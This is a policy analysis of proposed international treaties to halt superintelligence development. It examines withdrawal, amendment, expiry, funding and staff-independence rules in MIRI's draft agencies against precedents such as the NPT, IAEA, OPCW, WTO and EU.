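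Under Article XIII of Miotti's 2023 compute-cap treaty, a state can leave six months after giving notice and keep all its hardware. The MIRI drafters want to avoid this. At the chip speed they assume, a country with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, a hundred times the treaty's limit, within 12 days of leaving. Easy exit would make a future agency listen to its members, but the ban would last only as long as every major AI power wanted it to.

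The notes to both MIRI drafts suggest stronger barriers to withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either government permanently shut down the other's. Members could require new chips to have regular approval from several states to keep working, or keep important hardware in third countries that could seize it if the owner withdrew. The switches would at least give the two rivals equal power over each other. Requiring foreign approval for chips would be more dangerous for smaller members, because other governments could disable the chips of a country that had only complained.

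A fairer treaty could let a state leave the agency while remaining bound by the ban. The state would keep its chips for running existing AI systems if it accepted inspectors from another body named in the treaty. Other countries would still know how it used the chips, and the agency would lose a member without gaining that member's hardware. The draft allows for a special arrangement, but the departing state would be expected to negotiate it separately. A state would get better terms if it negotiated them before joining rather than under the threat of an air strike.

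### How North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea responded in March by giving the three months' notice of withdrawal that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. The two governments reached a deal in 1994 under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

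The threat to leave had therefore won real concessions, but for a government that was avoiding an inspection rather than resisting abuse by the agency. Under an AI treaty, if fear of departures made the ISIA respect its members, a state with a secret data centre could use the same fear to keep inspectors away.

The 1994 deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the following day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The other members never settled whether this withdrawal was valid. North Korea kept its reactor and the spent fuel that the IAEA had held under seal, and it extracted plutonium from the fuel for weapons. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

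The MIRI drafts improve on the Non-Proliferation Treaty by requiring a state to give up dangerous equipment before it leaves. But they do not prevent a government from suspending its notice after 11 months and claiming years later that only one month remains. A sentence restarting the full period after any suspension would solve this. The larger weakness is that Article XV depends on the departing state's cooperation. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government determined to build superintelligence would probably do the same.

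The drafters concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. They cite Resolution 1718, in which the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, as a precedent for acting against a former member. This is a weak precedent for Protective Actions. The Security Council has authority over every UN member regardless of which treaties that member has left, and the resolution did not authorise force. Article XII would let individual states attack a country that had left lawfully, without asking the Security Council.

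### Britain's departure from the EU

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets any member leave without giving a reason. Membership ends two years after the state gives notice, unless the two sides agree on another date or all the governments agree to extend the period. Britain gave notice in March 2017, obtained three extensions and left on 31 January 2020.

The prospect of a British exit led the other EU governments to offer Prime Minister David Cameron concessions in February 2016, before the referendum. These included limits on welfare payments to workers from other member countries, and would have taken effect if British voters had chosen to stay. The offer suggests that a credible threat to leave can influence an organisation, although Britain was one of the EU's largest economies and a smaller member might have received less.

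Britain's threat to leave the EU was credible partly because it could leave with its industry intact, although losing easy access to the EU's market was costly. A state leaving the ISIA would lose both foreign supplies and much of its own equipment.

Two of the EU's rules would still improve Article XV. In December 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that a state can cancel its withdrawal notice without the other states' consent at any time before it leaves, provided the decision is unconditional. A similar rule would let South Korea keep its remaining factories if the council corrected the abuse in month six. Article 50 also excludes the departing state from the other governments' discussions and decisions about its departure. Article XV has no such rule, so a departing council member could vote for a year on who should take over its chips.

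### Correcting a bad rule

Most states would rather fix an unfair rule than leave the treaty. In the September draft, fixing a voting rule is much harder than tightening a limit on AI. For example, members might discover that six of the fifteen council members can order an inspection at a poorly attended meeting. If they then wanted to require eight votes, any one of those six could block the amendment, while the same six could approve a lower global training limit at the next poorly attended meeting.

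The drafters cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent for a rigid amendment process, but that treaty's rule is less strict than theirs. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all the member nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's Board. It then binds only the states that ratify it.

The September draft has a shortcut for amendments that the council recommends, which gives governments 90 days to object. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a close precedent, but it uses the shortcut only for administrative and technical changes. The MIRI draft applies it to the whole treaty, including its basic obligations. A government distracted by an election could miss the deadline and leave its country bound by duties that its parliament never approved.

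An amendment to the IAEA's statute binds all members once two thirds have accepted it, but the right to withdraw protects states that refuse it. This is reasonable because a country that leaves the IAEA keeps its reactors. An outvoted state at the ISIA, however, would have to either accept a rule it thinks unfair or lose its AI chips.

The ISIA could instead use different procedures for different amendments. Three quarters of the members could change quorums, deadlines and rights of appeal, so that those who benefit from a flaw could not protect it forever. Amendments that give states new duties could still need every member's consent.

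### What a review conference can do

The MIRI drafters set reviews three years apart because AI changes quickly, and they think the interval may need to be shorter. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a 10^24 FLOP training run at the first review could produce a system that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the treaty began. The drafts' research bans should slow this improvement, but nobody knows by how much.

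A conference also needs the power to act on what it learns. Article XIV of both MIRI drafts has the conference assess whether the treaty is achieving its purposes, but gives it no authority to overrule the council or change a rule. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. They have relied instead on agreements at their review conferences to adapt it, which depends on goodwill. The 2015 conference ended without an agreed document because of a dispute about a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the final text over passages about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its forces had occupied.

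A conference without binding powers could still expose selective enforcement if the ISIA published the number of inspections in each country, the average wait for approval of a training run and every exemption it had granted. If Indian developers waited five times as long as American ones for similar runs, the agency would have to explain the difference in front of all its members. Article XIV does not require the agency to supply any of this information.

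### Treaties that had an end date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how an expiry date can give weaker members influence. The United States and the Soviet Union originally proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy and other states without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them permanently. As a compromise, members would meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not choose to end it immediately.

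That conference met in New York in 1995. In return for an indefinite extension, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals, including completing a nuclear test-ban treaty by 1996. The conference also adopted a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments completed the test-ban treaty on time, but by 2025 it was still not in force, and the Middle East zone did not exist. The non-nuclear states had already used their leverage and could not withdraw the extension when the nuclear powers disappointed them. A series of ten-year extensions would have kept pressure on the nuclear powers, but would have risked the treaty one day ending.

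The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by six countries in 1952, had a fixed term of 50 years. It expired in July 2002 with little disruption, because its members had merged its main institutions with those of the other European communities in 1967, and the EU could carry out its remaining tasks under general EU law. Officials had little reason to behave better because of the expiry date, since few of those in office during the early decades would still be there in 2002. An AI agency could end as smoothly only if another body were ready to continue its monitoring.

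The US-Russian treaty New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a binding replacement, so the last legal limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals ended while relations between the two countries were poor.

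But unlimited duration would not necessarily have saved New START. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had no end date, yet the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. The notes to the MIRI draft mention this example. A great power can abandon either kind of treaty, but limits with an expiry date lapse unless both governments act to preserve them. An unlimited treaty continues until one government decides to leave and accepts the blame.

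### Whether an AI ban should expire

The main objection to a sunset clause is that states would prepare for the day the ban ended. Each would have a reason to collect chips and train engineers beforehand, and to suspect its rivals of doing the same. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI lists among its precedents, had this problem. It limited the world's largest navies until the end of 1936, and would have continued after that unless a member gave notice to end it. Japan gave notice in 1934 and started designing the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. Britain began building two new battleships the day after the limits ended.

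An AI race could start faster than a naval one. A battleship took years to build, but the November draft leaves existing AI chips in use, so countries would have the hardware to begin training runs the day the ban lapsed. If the drafters are right that one such run might cause human extinction, an automatic end to the ban is too dangerous.

*A Narrow Path* gives 20 years as the time its first set of measures is expected to work, not as a sunset clause. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty by Scholefield and colleagues also sets no calendar date and instead ties a pause to whether safety institutes consider a model's risk unacceptable.

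The argument against letting the ban expire applies much less strongly to the agency's powers. The prohibition on superintelligence could be permanent, while the council's authority to confiscate chips, or the technical staff's authority to interpret research bans, could end after six years unless members renewed it. If a renewal failed, states would still have to obey the training limits and admit inspectors. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would suit this approach, since negotiators could give each of its separate protocols a different duration. The agency itself could also start temporarily, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did in 1964 under an interim agreement that its members later replaced.

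The voting rule for renewal matters as much as the date. From 2022 the EU renewed its freeze on Russia's central bank assets every six months, and each renewal needed every government's consent. Hungary could have released about €210 billion by withholding its vote. In December 2025 the other governments removed that danger by adopting, by qualified majority, a freeze with no fixed end date. If the November draft required the United States and China to agree on each renewal, either country could cripple the agency by doing nothing, and still keep all its own AI chips. Renewal by a majority of all members, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be safer.

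A ban without an expiry date also needs a way to end if researchers learn to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and they expect the world to use that time to solve the safety problems before building superintelligence. They do not specify what evidence would show that the problems had been solved. The September drafters deliberately left out a plan for resuming development because they think governments can agree to stop the race without first agreeing on what should follow.

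Whether the ban continues then depends on who can amend Article I, which contains the basic prohibition. In the September design, any member could keep the ban in place forever, even if every other government and most scientists thought it was no longer necessary. In the November design, the United States and China could lift it by themselves and could write the amendment so that only their own laboratories may build superintelligence.

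## Who pays for the agency

Governments that cannot amend a treaty can try to restrain its agency by refusing to fund it. If most members cut the budget together, they can shrink an agency that abuses its powers. But if one government supplies much of the agency's income, it can threaten to stop inspections without support from other members, and the agency's officials may begin to consult it before making decisions.

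### The funding clauses

Under Article III of the September draft from *If Anyone Builds It*, every member state owes the ISIA an *assessed contribution*, a payment fixed by a scale based on the UN's. The Executive Council sets the scale's floor and ceiling.

The UN scale starts from each country's national income and gives reductions for debt and for low income per person. The minimum share is 0.001%, or $34,504 in 2026, and the maximum is 22%, which the United States pays. According to Schaefer (2026), a critic of UN funding who testified to the US Congress, more than two thirds of the UN's 193 members pay less than their share of world income because of the reductions and the maximum.

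The ISIA's council could use its control of the ceiling on contributions to reward or punish a large payer. For example, a majority bloc could lower the ceiling for a friendly United States and leave the other members to pay the difference. The conference adopts the budget and could reject it, but Article III does not let it set the ceiling.

The largest payers would probably demand more control over spending than one vote each gives them. At a thinly attended conference, 49 states could pass a budget, and if they were the smallest contributors, they would together pay less than 1% of it. The United States, China, Britain and France, four of the five permanent council members, would pay about half.

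Member states may also donate to the ISIA for safety research and for helping other members, for instance with testing facilities. The clause sensibly omits inspections from these purposes, because a government should not be able to pay for extra inspections of its rivals. A rich state could still fund projects in countries whose votes it wants when the conference elects the council.

In the November draft by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay for the CTB, and they would set the scale of contributions themselves. As a member outside the Council, India would owe nothing, but it could not pressure the CTB by withholding money.

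The 2023 compute-cap treaty has no funding rule because it leaves its agency to later negotiations. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on national safety institutes, so a government could weaken the testing of its own companies by cutting its institute's budget. If the IAIO became a public-private partnership, one of the forms its designers consider, it might depend on money from the AI industry. In a joint laboratory where votes depend on investment, large investors would openly gain control.

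### An invented budget

Suppose either agency needs $1 billion a year, and the CTB's two payers split its budget equally. Both assumptions are invented, but the ISIA's shares are realistic because they come from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), which lists shares of 22% for the United States, 20% for China, 6.9% for Japan and 3.9% for France.

In this example, the agency has no savings and spends at an even rate. The United States pays nothing, and every other government pays in full on 1 January. The table also includes an ISIA that limits each member's contribution to 10% of the budget.

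| Agency | American share | Money left | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIA, UN-style scale | $220 million | $780 million | 12 October |
| ISIA, 10% cap | $100 million | $900 million | 25 November |
| CTB, equal shares | $500 million | $500 million | 2 July |

Under the UN-style scale, the ISIA could finish the year if the other members paid 28% more. China's bill would rise by about $56 million and Japan's by about $20 million. China would then supply 26% of the money and become the agency's new dominant payer.

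China would have to double its payment to keep the CTB running. It would then be paying the whole cost of a body that inspects American data centres, and the United States would have good reason to distrust the results.

A founder could probably cause the same shortage without breaking any rule, by refusing to agree on the scale that sets what each government owes. Under the draft, "proposed changes are not adopted" when consensus fails. This rule might keep an existing budget in force, but it would not give the agency its first budget.

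### How the IAEA's payers restrain it

The IAEA also derives its scale of contributions from the UN's. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the 2026 base rate for the United States, the largest payer, at 25%, compared with 22% at the UN. The total assessment is about €439 million, including €172 million for inspections and related work. Some members pay a reduced share of that €172 million, and 32 others make up the difference.

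In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former IAEA chief of staff, write that the United States and China together account for 45% of the agency's budget. They trace its tight finances to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large, mostly Western contributors. In the 1980s the group began to limit budget growth across the UN system to inflation ("zero real growth"). It later moved towards allowing no increase at all ("zero nominal growth").

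The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, told the IAEA's budget committee that freezing the 2027 budget instead of adjusting it for prices meant a further cut of 3.8%. Ten years of freezes at that rate would reduce the agency's buying power by nearly a third.

A budget freeze limits an agency's ambitions, because officials cannot open a new department without closing something else, but it limits necessary inspections just as much. The IAEA had to take on difficult work in Iraq and Iran during these years, and the ISIA might have to monitor more data centres every year.

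The IAEA has filled part of the gap with voluntary money, which donors often give for programmes they care about. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442 million out of total resources of €759 million. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* labels some planned activities "unfunded" until extra money arrives. Carlson and Tilemann warn that voluntary funding can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. They give no example of a donor changing an inspector's findings. The more likely effect is that work without a donor is delayed.

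The United States also withheld assessed payments during its 1982 walkout over the Israeli delegation's credentials, and returned in 1983 once the IAEA confirmed that Israel was still a full member. One can defend this as correcting an abuse, but if a small country had been treated the same way, withholding its 0.001% share would not have forced the agency to respond.

### When large payers stop paying

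By May 2026, members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, an increase the EU (2026) called unprecedented. The EU's June statement, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), relays the director-general's warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors. Carlson and Tilemann say the American and Chinese delays amount to bullying, though late payment alone does not prove that either government wanted something in return.

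The OPCW, the model for the ISIA's structure, had a similar crisis. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026. An expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* said the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. The unpaid €13.6 million exceeded the OPCW's €8 million reserve, which would cover about five weeks of spending.

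The OPCW had used up that reserve, so its new head told staff that operations would pause in December. The pause could delay the destruction of chemical weapons that inspectors had found in Syria after Bashar al-Assad's fall, without any government having to vote against that work.

Assessed contributions are a legal obligation, but national parliaments control the money. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* notes that the US Congress has capped American payments for UN peacekeeping below the 26.94% share that the UN assessed. An AI agency could therefore lose income even if an American president wanted to pay in full.

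At the UN, as at the IAEA, a member loses its vote once it owes about two years of contributions. In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget, enough to keep its vote for 2027. It still owed $1.3 billion, according to UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*. An American official had said that payments would depend on further UN reforms.

The rule therefore gets a large contributor to pay something but leaves it plenty of room to bargain. In the invented ISIA budget, the United States could fall almost $440 million behind before it lost its vote. Neither MIRI draft includes a penalty for late payment in Article III. Loss of voting rights, the usual penalty, would make little sense at the CTB, because taking away one founder's vote would leave the other in sole control.

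Large payers sometimes have a fair complaint. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, said in August 2026 that he did not find it "illogical" for the United States to withhold money from the UN, because it pays 22–25% and dislikes the institution's direction. He added that members must still pay what they owe. Grossi was then seeking to become UN secretary-general, an appointment the United States can veto, so he had a reason to be tactful.

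### The WTO's budget

A government can also use budget negotiations to weaken one part of an organisation. China and Russia have blocked or cut funding for UN investigations into human rights abuses, according to research by Raphaël Viana David that GZERO Media describes. The United States did something similar to the WTO's Appellate Body.

In late 2019 the United States objected to the WTO's next budget because it included money for the appeals judges. The WTO's founding agreement lets a two-thirds majority adopt a budget, provided that majority includes more than half of the members. But in practice the members decide by consensus, so they compromised by adopting a budget for one year instead of the usual two and limiting the judges' fees to 100,000 Swiss francs. The cut probably did little to cause the Appellate Body's collapse, because blocked appointments were already closing it. But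 the compromise shows that a member can win a concession on the budget even when the formal rules give it no veto.

The United States later paused its payments to the WTO as a whole. It owes about 11% of the WTO's budget, based on its share of world trade. GDN Online reported that an American delegate told a budget meeting in March 2025 that payments for 2024 and 2025 were on hold. According to Deccan Herald, the WTO placed the United States in its first category of arrears, alongside members such as Bolivia and Gabon. A country in this category cannot chair WTO bodies, but it can still block a consensus.

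The United States had fallen back into arrears with the WTO by March 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*. Le Poidevin reported that the WTO planned to cut spending from 204.9 million Swiss francs to 183.4 million, and that 29 members were under penalties for late payment. The planned cut is almost as large as one year's American contribution, so even a member that contributes 11% of the budget can do noticeable damage by not paying. However, the WTO could absorb this loss more easily than the CTB could absorb the loss of half its income.

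### The EU's own revenue

The EU calls its income *own resources* because it has a legal right to the money. Member states collect import duties for the EU and keep 25% to cover the cost of collection. They also make payments based on value-added tax, unrecycled plastic packaging and national income. The payments based on national income are the largest source, so the EU still depends heavily on national treasuries.

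The main difference is that an EU member cannot easily hold back its share. Late payments carry interest, and the European Commission can sue. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that Britain had failed to collect enough duty on Chinese textiles and shoes while it was a member. Britain later paid the EU more than €2 billion, even though it had already left.

The EU also has rules that keep its institutions running if a government holds up the next budget. All member governments must agree on spending ceilings for at least five years at a time, in practice seven. If they miss the deadline, the ceilings for the final year of the old period continue. If governments and the European Parliament cannot agree on an annual budget, the EU can generally spend up to one twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

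An AI agency could copy this model with a small levy on chip sales. At 0.1%, every $100 billion of sales would bring in $100 million. But the agency would earn more when companies sold more chips, which is an awkward incentive for a body meant to restrain AI. The levy would also depend on the few governments that could collect it from the largest chip companies, especially the United States. As the revenue became more secure, members could do less about an abusive agency. Unlike the EU, the ISIA would have no elected parliament or court to check how it spends its money.

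### Rules for cutting money together

A good funding rule would let a majority of members cut the agency's budget but make it hard for one member to do so alone. The simplest first step is to cap each member's share. Swedish prime minister Olof Palme suggested in 1985 that no country should pay more than 10% of the UN's budget, but governments did not adopt the idea. In the invented ISIA budget, a 10% cap would more than halve the loss if the United States stopped paying. Members other than the United States and China would have to pay 38% more every year, raising Japan's bill from $69 million to $96 million.

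Large payers might accept a cap on their share, since it saves them money. The UN lowered its ceiling from 25% to 22% in 2000, after Congress made repaying American arrears conditional on a lower share. Poorer states may object more strongly, so the ISIA could exempt them from the resulting increase in other members' shares and charge the other rich members more.

The agency would also need a reserve large enough to cover its biggest payer's contribution for a year, which would be $100 million with a 10% cap. Only the conference should be able to release it, because a director-general with free access to savings could ignore the members for months. The agency could fill the reserve with money left over at the end of each year. The UN's rules have required it to return such money to its members, but the General Assembly approved a four-year trial of a different rule in June 2026, according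 to Bloomberg's *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments*.

A two-year budget would give governments fewer chances to demand concessions, and the EU's monthly rule would keep inspectors at work during a deadlock. But automatic funding would also protect an agency that was abusing its powers. The conference could therefore be allowed to cut most parts of the budget at any time by simple majority, while cuts to inspections would require a two-thirds majority. For example, if the Research Controls division kept reinterpreting its rules to ban harmless research, the members could reduce its staff without closing the inspectorate.

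Donors should pay voluntary contributions into a common fund and let the conference decide how to spend them. Members that withhold their assessed contributions could lose their votes, including any permanent seat's vote on the council, after six months instead of two years. In the invented budget with a 10% cap, the United States would then lose its vote once it owed $50 million.

None of these rules would force the United States or China to pay, but the ISIA could keep operating for a year without either one's contribution. The CTB cannot cap each member's share below 50% while only two members pay. Other members could contribute, but they would then have a strong argument for seats on the council.

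## Independence of the director-general and staff

Governments can influence an agency by choosing its head or employing its inspectors, even without changing its budget. In both MIRI drafts, the director-general can change the training limits for thirty days without a vote, so who holds the post matters more than at most international organisations.

### Choosing the head

Under the September draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Executive Council appoints the ISIA's director-general by a two-thirds vote. At a full meeting this takes ten of fifteen votes, so no government can appoint or block a candidate alone. The conference of all members has no role in the appointment, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW both require approval from their own conferences.

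| Agency | Who appoints the head | Term | Who can remove the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIA | Two thirds of the council | 4 years, renewable once | Two thirds of the council |
| CTB | United States and China, jointly | 4 years, renewable once | Probably both, jointly |
| IAEA | Board, with the General Conference's approval | 4 years, no limit on renewals | Statute has no rule |
| OPCW | Conference, on the council's recommendation | 4 years, renewable once | Convention has no rule |

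The November draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, and appointing a director-general must count as one. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the post vacant, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. The CTB proposes changes to the limits through its director-general, so a vacancy would favour whichever government wanted looser limits.

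Neither draft provides for an acting head. When the IAEA's Yukiya Amano died in office in July 2019, the Board named an acting director-general within days, but a council of two might not agree even on a temporary appointment. The drafts could require the two governments to choose a deputy when they choose the head, and let the deputy take over automatically if the post falls vacant.

The possibility of a second term is a less obvious threat to the director-general's independence. To be reappointed, a director-general needs the agreement of ten governments under the September draft, and of both the United States and China under the November draft. In the fourth year, the head of the CTB might therefore hesitate to report a violation in either country. The president of the European Central Bank serves a single eight-year term for this kind of reason. A single six-year term would suit an AI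 agency, but a bad appointee would also stay longer, so the agency would need effective rules for removal.

### Removing the head

Both drafts let the council recall the director-general, and neither lists grounds for doing so. In the September design, ten governments could dismiss a director-general for taking bribes or for reporting an inconvenient violation, without having to state their reason.

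The November draft doesn't define "proactive", so it is less certain who can recall the CTB's head. A recall probably needs both founders' votes, because it changes who runs the agency, and under the draft "proposed changes are not adopted" without consensus. Individual members have a veto only over the CTB's decisions. One could still argue that a recall is a form of oversight, like a veto, and that either founder can use it alone.

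If the United States and China must both agree to remove the director-general, China could protect one whom the United States had caught passing American secrets to Beijing. If either country can act alone, the director-general could lose the job by ruling against it. Stating the grounds for removal would help with both problems. The agreement could require removal for bribery, leaking secrets or taking orders from a government, once independent judges had found the accusation true. Under a similar EU rule, the Court of Justice can force a member of the European Commission to retire for serious misconduct, at the request of the member governments or the Commission itself.

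### The dismissal of José Bustani

The OPCW's members removed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in 2002, two years after unanimously giving him a second term. The United States had accused him of mismanagement and of taking initiatives without consulting members. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was preparing the case for war.

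In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in the director-general, José Bustani. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion needed two thirds of all 41 members and failed. The United States then took the matter to a special session of the conference, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the governments present had voted to remove him.

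The September draft's ambiguity about how to count a majority also affects recalls. If seven of the fifteen council members abstained, a similar share to that at the OPCW conference, six votes to two would be enough to remove the director-general if abstentions were excluded, as they were at the conference, but ten votes would be needed if all members were counted. Adding the words "of all members" could prevent a repeat of Bustani's case.

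Bustani challenged his dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from the staff of many international bodies. According to the pleadings reproduced by Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, he argued that "lack of confidence" was an extremely vague and subjective reason and that the conference had bowed to political pressure. The tribunal set aside the dismissal in *Judgment No. 2232* in July 2003. The judges reasoned that officials would be exposed to political pressure if governments could end a fixed term whenever they liked. They accepted that an organization's head might have to be dismissed in exceptional cases, but only for very serious reasons and after a fair hearing before an independent body.

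Lawyers disagree about whether a staff tribunal should review a decision to remove the head of an international organisation. The commentary *Casenote* points out that the head has a dual position and is more than an employee. Governments may reasonably want to replace a senior officer they no longer trust, even one who has broken no rule. This argument is stronger at an AI agency, whose head could halt training runs worldwide.

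The judgment also came too late to protect the office. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary and €50,000 for moral injury, but by then an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, had been running the OPCW for a year. Governments might willingly pay that much for a more compliant director-general. An ISIA director-general might not get compensation at all, since the September draft names no tribunal for the agency's staff. A better procedure would require a hearing before removal. The council could suspend the director-general on full pay while the deputy took over, and judges would rule within a month or two.

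### Instructions from governments

Article VII of the IAEA's statute forbids the director-general and staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency. Each member state promises not to try to influence them in their duties. The article also bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work. The director-general swears an oath, published by the IAEA, not to accept instructions from "any Government or other authority external to the Agency".

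The notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quote the secrecy rule from Article VII of the IAEA Statute but omit its ban on taking outside instructions, and neither MIRI draft contains such a ban. This matters because both drafts give national officials a role in the agency. Under the September notes, diplomats and technical experts from member states would staff the ISIA. The representatives whom members send to the Research Controls division would normally speak for their governments, so South Korea could order its representatives to protect Samsung while they help classify research on chip design. The drafters could make these representatives an advisory committee and leave classification to staff who had sworn an oath like the IAEA's.

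Scher and colleagues try less hard to make staff neutral. The United States and China would provide both the inspectors at training sites and the auditors who work inside high-risk organisations. This may be more realistic than expecting either government to trust a neutral official.

Copying Article VII into the November draft would solve only part of this problem, because the ban covers only instructions from outside the agency. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026) for *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf points out that the director-general works under the Board and that member states give him instructions. He must still be impartial. The IAEA's Board has 35 states, whereas instructions at the CTB would come from the United States and China, so an order they gave together through the council would be internal and lawful. The ban would still stop either country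 from giving secret orders alone.

An oath doesn't guarantee independence. In October 2009, shortly before Amano took office at the IAEA, an American diplomat reported in a cable, later leaked, that Amano was firmly on the American side on every key strategic decision. Amano's record is mixed evidence for the diplomat's account. Under him, the IAEA pressed Iran hard over its past weapons research, but it also repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal while the Trump administration was attacking the deal.

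Staff need protection from governments as well as rules against taking instructions from them. In 2019 Iran briefly stopped an IAEA inspector from leaving the country, claiming she had tested positive for traces of explosives. Most international organisations have agreements that protect their staff from arrest for their official work. Neither MIRI draft has an article on immunity, so a government that disliked an inspector's report could prosecute the inspector for espionage.

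The 2023 compute-cap treaty also leaves these questions for later. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the independence of the safety institutes' staff would depend on each country's civil service law.

### Experts from the companies they inspect

An AI agency would have to recruit from the industry it inspects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They base this partly on the 2,708 people whom six developers listed as contributors to major models. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model.

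A ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude most of the people able to recognise a disguised training run. The agency could instead bar inspectors from checking their former employers for a few years. Google's list has 1,135 names, or 42% of the total for the six developers. If the agency's staff came from the six in the same proportions, more than half could still inspect Google. But about 80% would come from the three American developers, and China would probably demand more balanced recruitment.

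Owning shares in AI companies gives officials a direct conflict of interest. Suppose the official who reviews the training limits holds $5 million of stock in an AI company, and a higher limit would raise its value by 10%. The official would stand to gain $500,000 by recommending the change. A *blind trust*, where a manager trades without telling the owner, works poorly for a private company whose shares are hard to sell, because the official would know the trust still held them. Britain faced a similar problem in 2023, when it chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the largest models.

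Neither MIRI draft has a rule on staff shareholdings or on staff's earlier and later employment. The EU's staff rules cover all of these. Officials may not take instructions from outside or handle matters in which they have a personal interest, and they may not hold a stake in a company they supervise if it could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, they must report any new job, and the institution can forbid the job if it relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests. For the first year, former senior officials normally may not lobby their old colleagues on matters they used to handle.

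The AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises the European Commission on large models to be independent of AI developers, take no instructions and publish a declaration of their interests. The ISIA could require the same declaration from its staff.

Rules for an agency's staff don't cover the politicians who direct it. Cédric O was France's digital minister until May 2022, and later advised and held shares in the French AI developer Mistral. In late 2023 he publicly criticised the draft AI Act's rules for large models, while the French government argued for weaker ones. France's ethics authority had restricted his contacts with former government colleagues for three years, and he said he had followed its conditions. The case doesn't show that he changed France's position, since the government had its own reasons to protect a national company, but it suggests that an AI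 treaty should apply its rules on shares and later jobs to council delegates as well as inspectors.

Governments can also offer attractive jobs, such as the UN post that Grossi sought while still running the IAEA. Barring directors-general from seeking another international post until a year after they leave office would reduce the temptation to please governments, though it might discourage good candidates.

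An AI agency would have an unusual way to enforce limits on where its staff work after they leave. Article IX of both MIRI drafts lets the Research Controls division monitor the employment of people who have worked on restricted research. The monitoring is meant to find secret AI projects, but the agency could use the same records to check whether a former inspector had joined a company he or she used to inspect.

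### Staff who report the agency

Both drafts protect people who report illegal AI projects. Article X of the September draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies protects as a whistleblower anyone who in good faith gives the ISIA or a member state credible information about a treaty violation or another serious risk of human extinction. Member states must prevent retaliation, including against relatives, and offer asylum. Confidentiality agreements cannot block such reports.

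The draft's whistleblower protection is much weaker for someone who reports the ISIA itself. Suppose an ISIA employee learns that the director-general takes orders from Washington. The draft doesn't forbid this, so the employee would not be reporting a treaty violation. An employee who reported a colleague for selling a company's secrets would have a better claim, because the treaty requires the agency to protect those secrets. Even then, only member states have a duty to prevent retaliation. The ISIA could dismiss the employee without facing Article XI's penalties for mistreating whistleblowers, which apply to states.

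The official reporting channel also belongs to the agency. An employee could go to a member state instead, but that government might use the information for its own purposes. Article X doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press.

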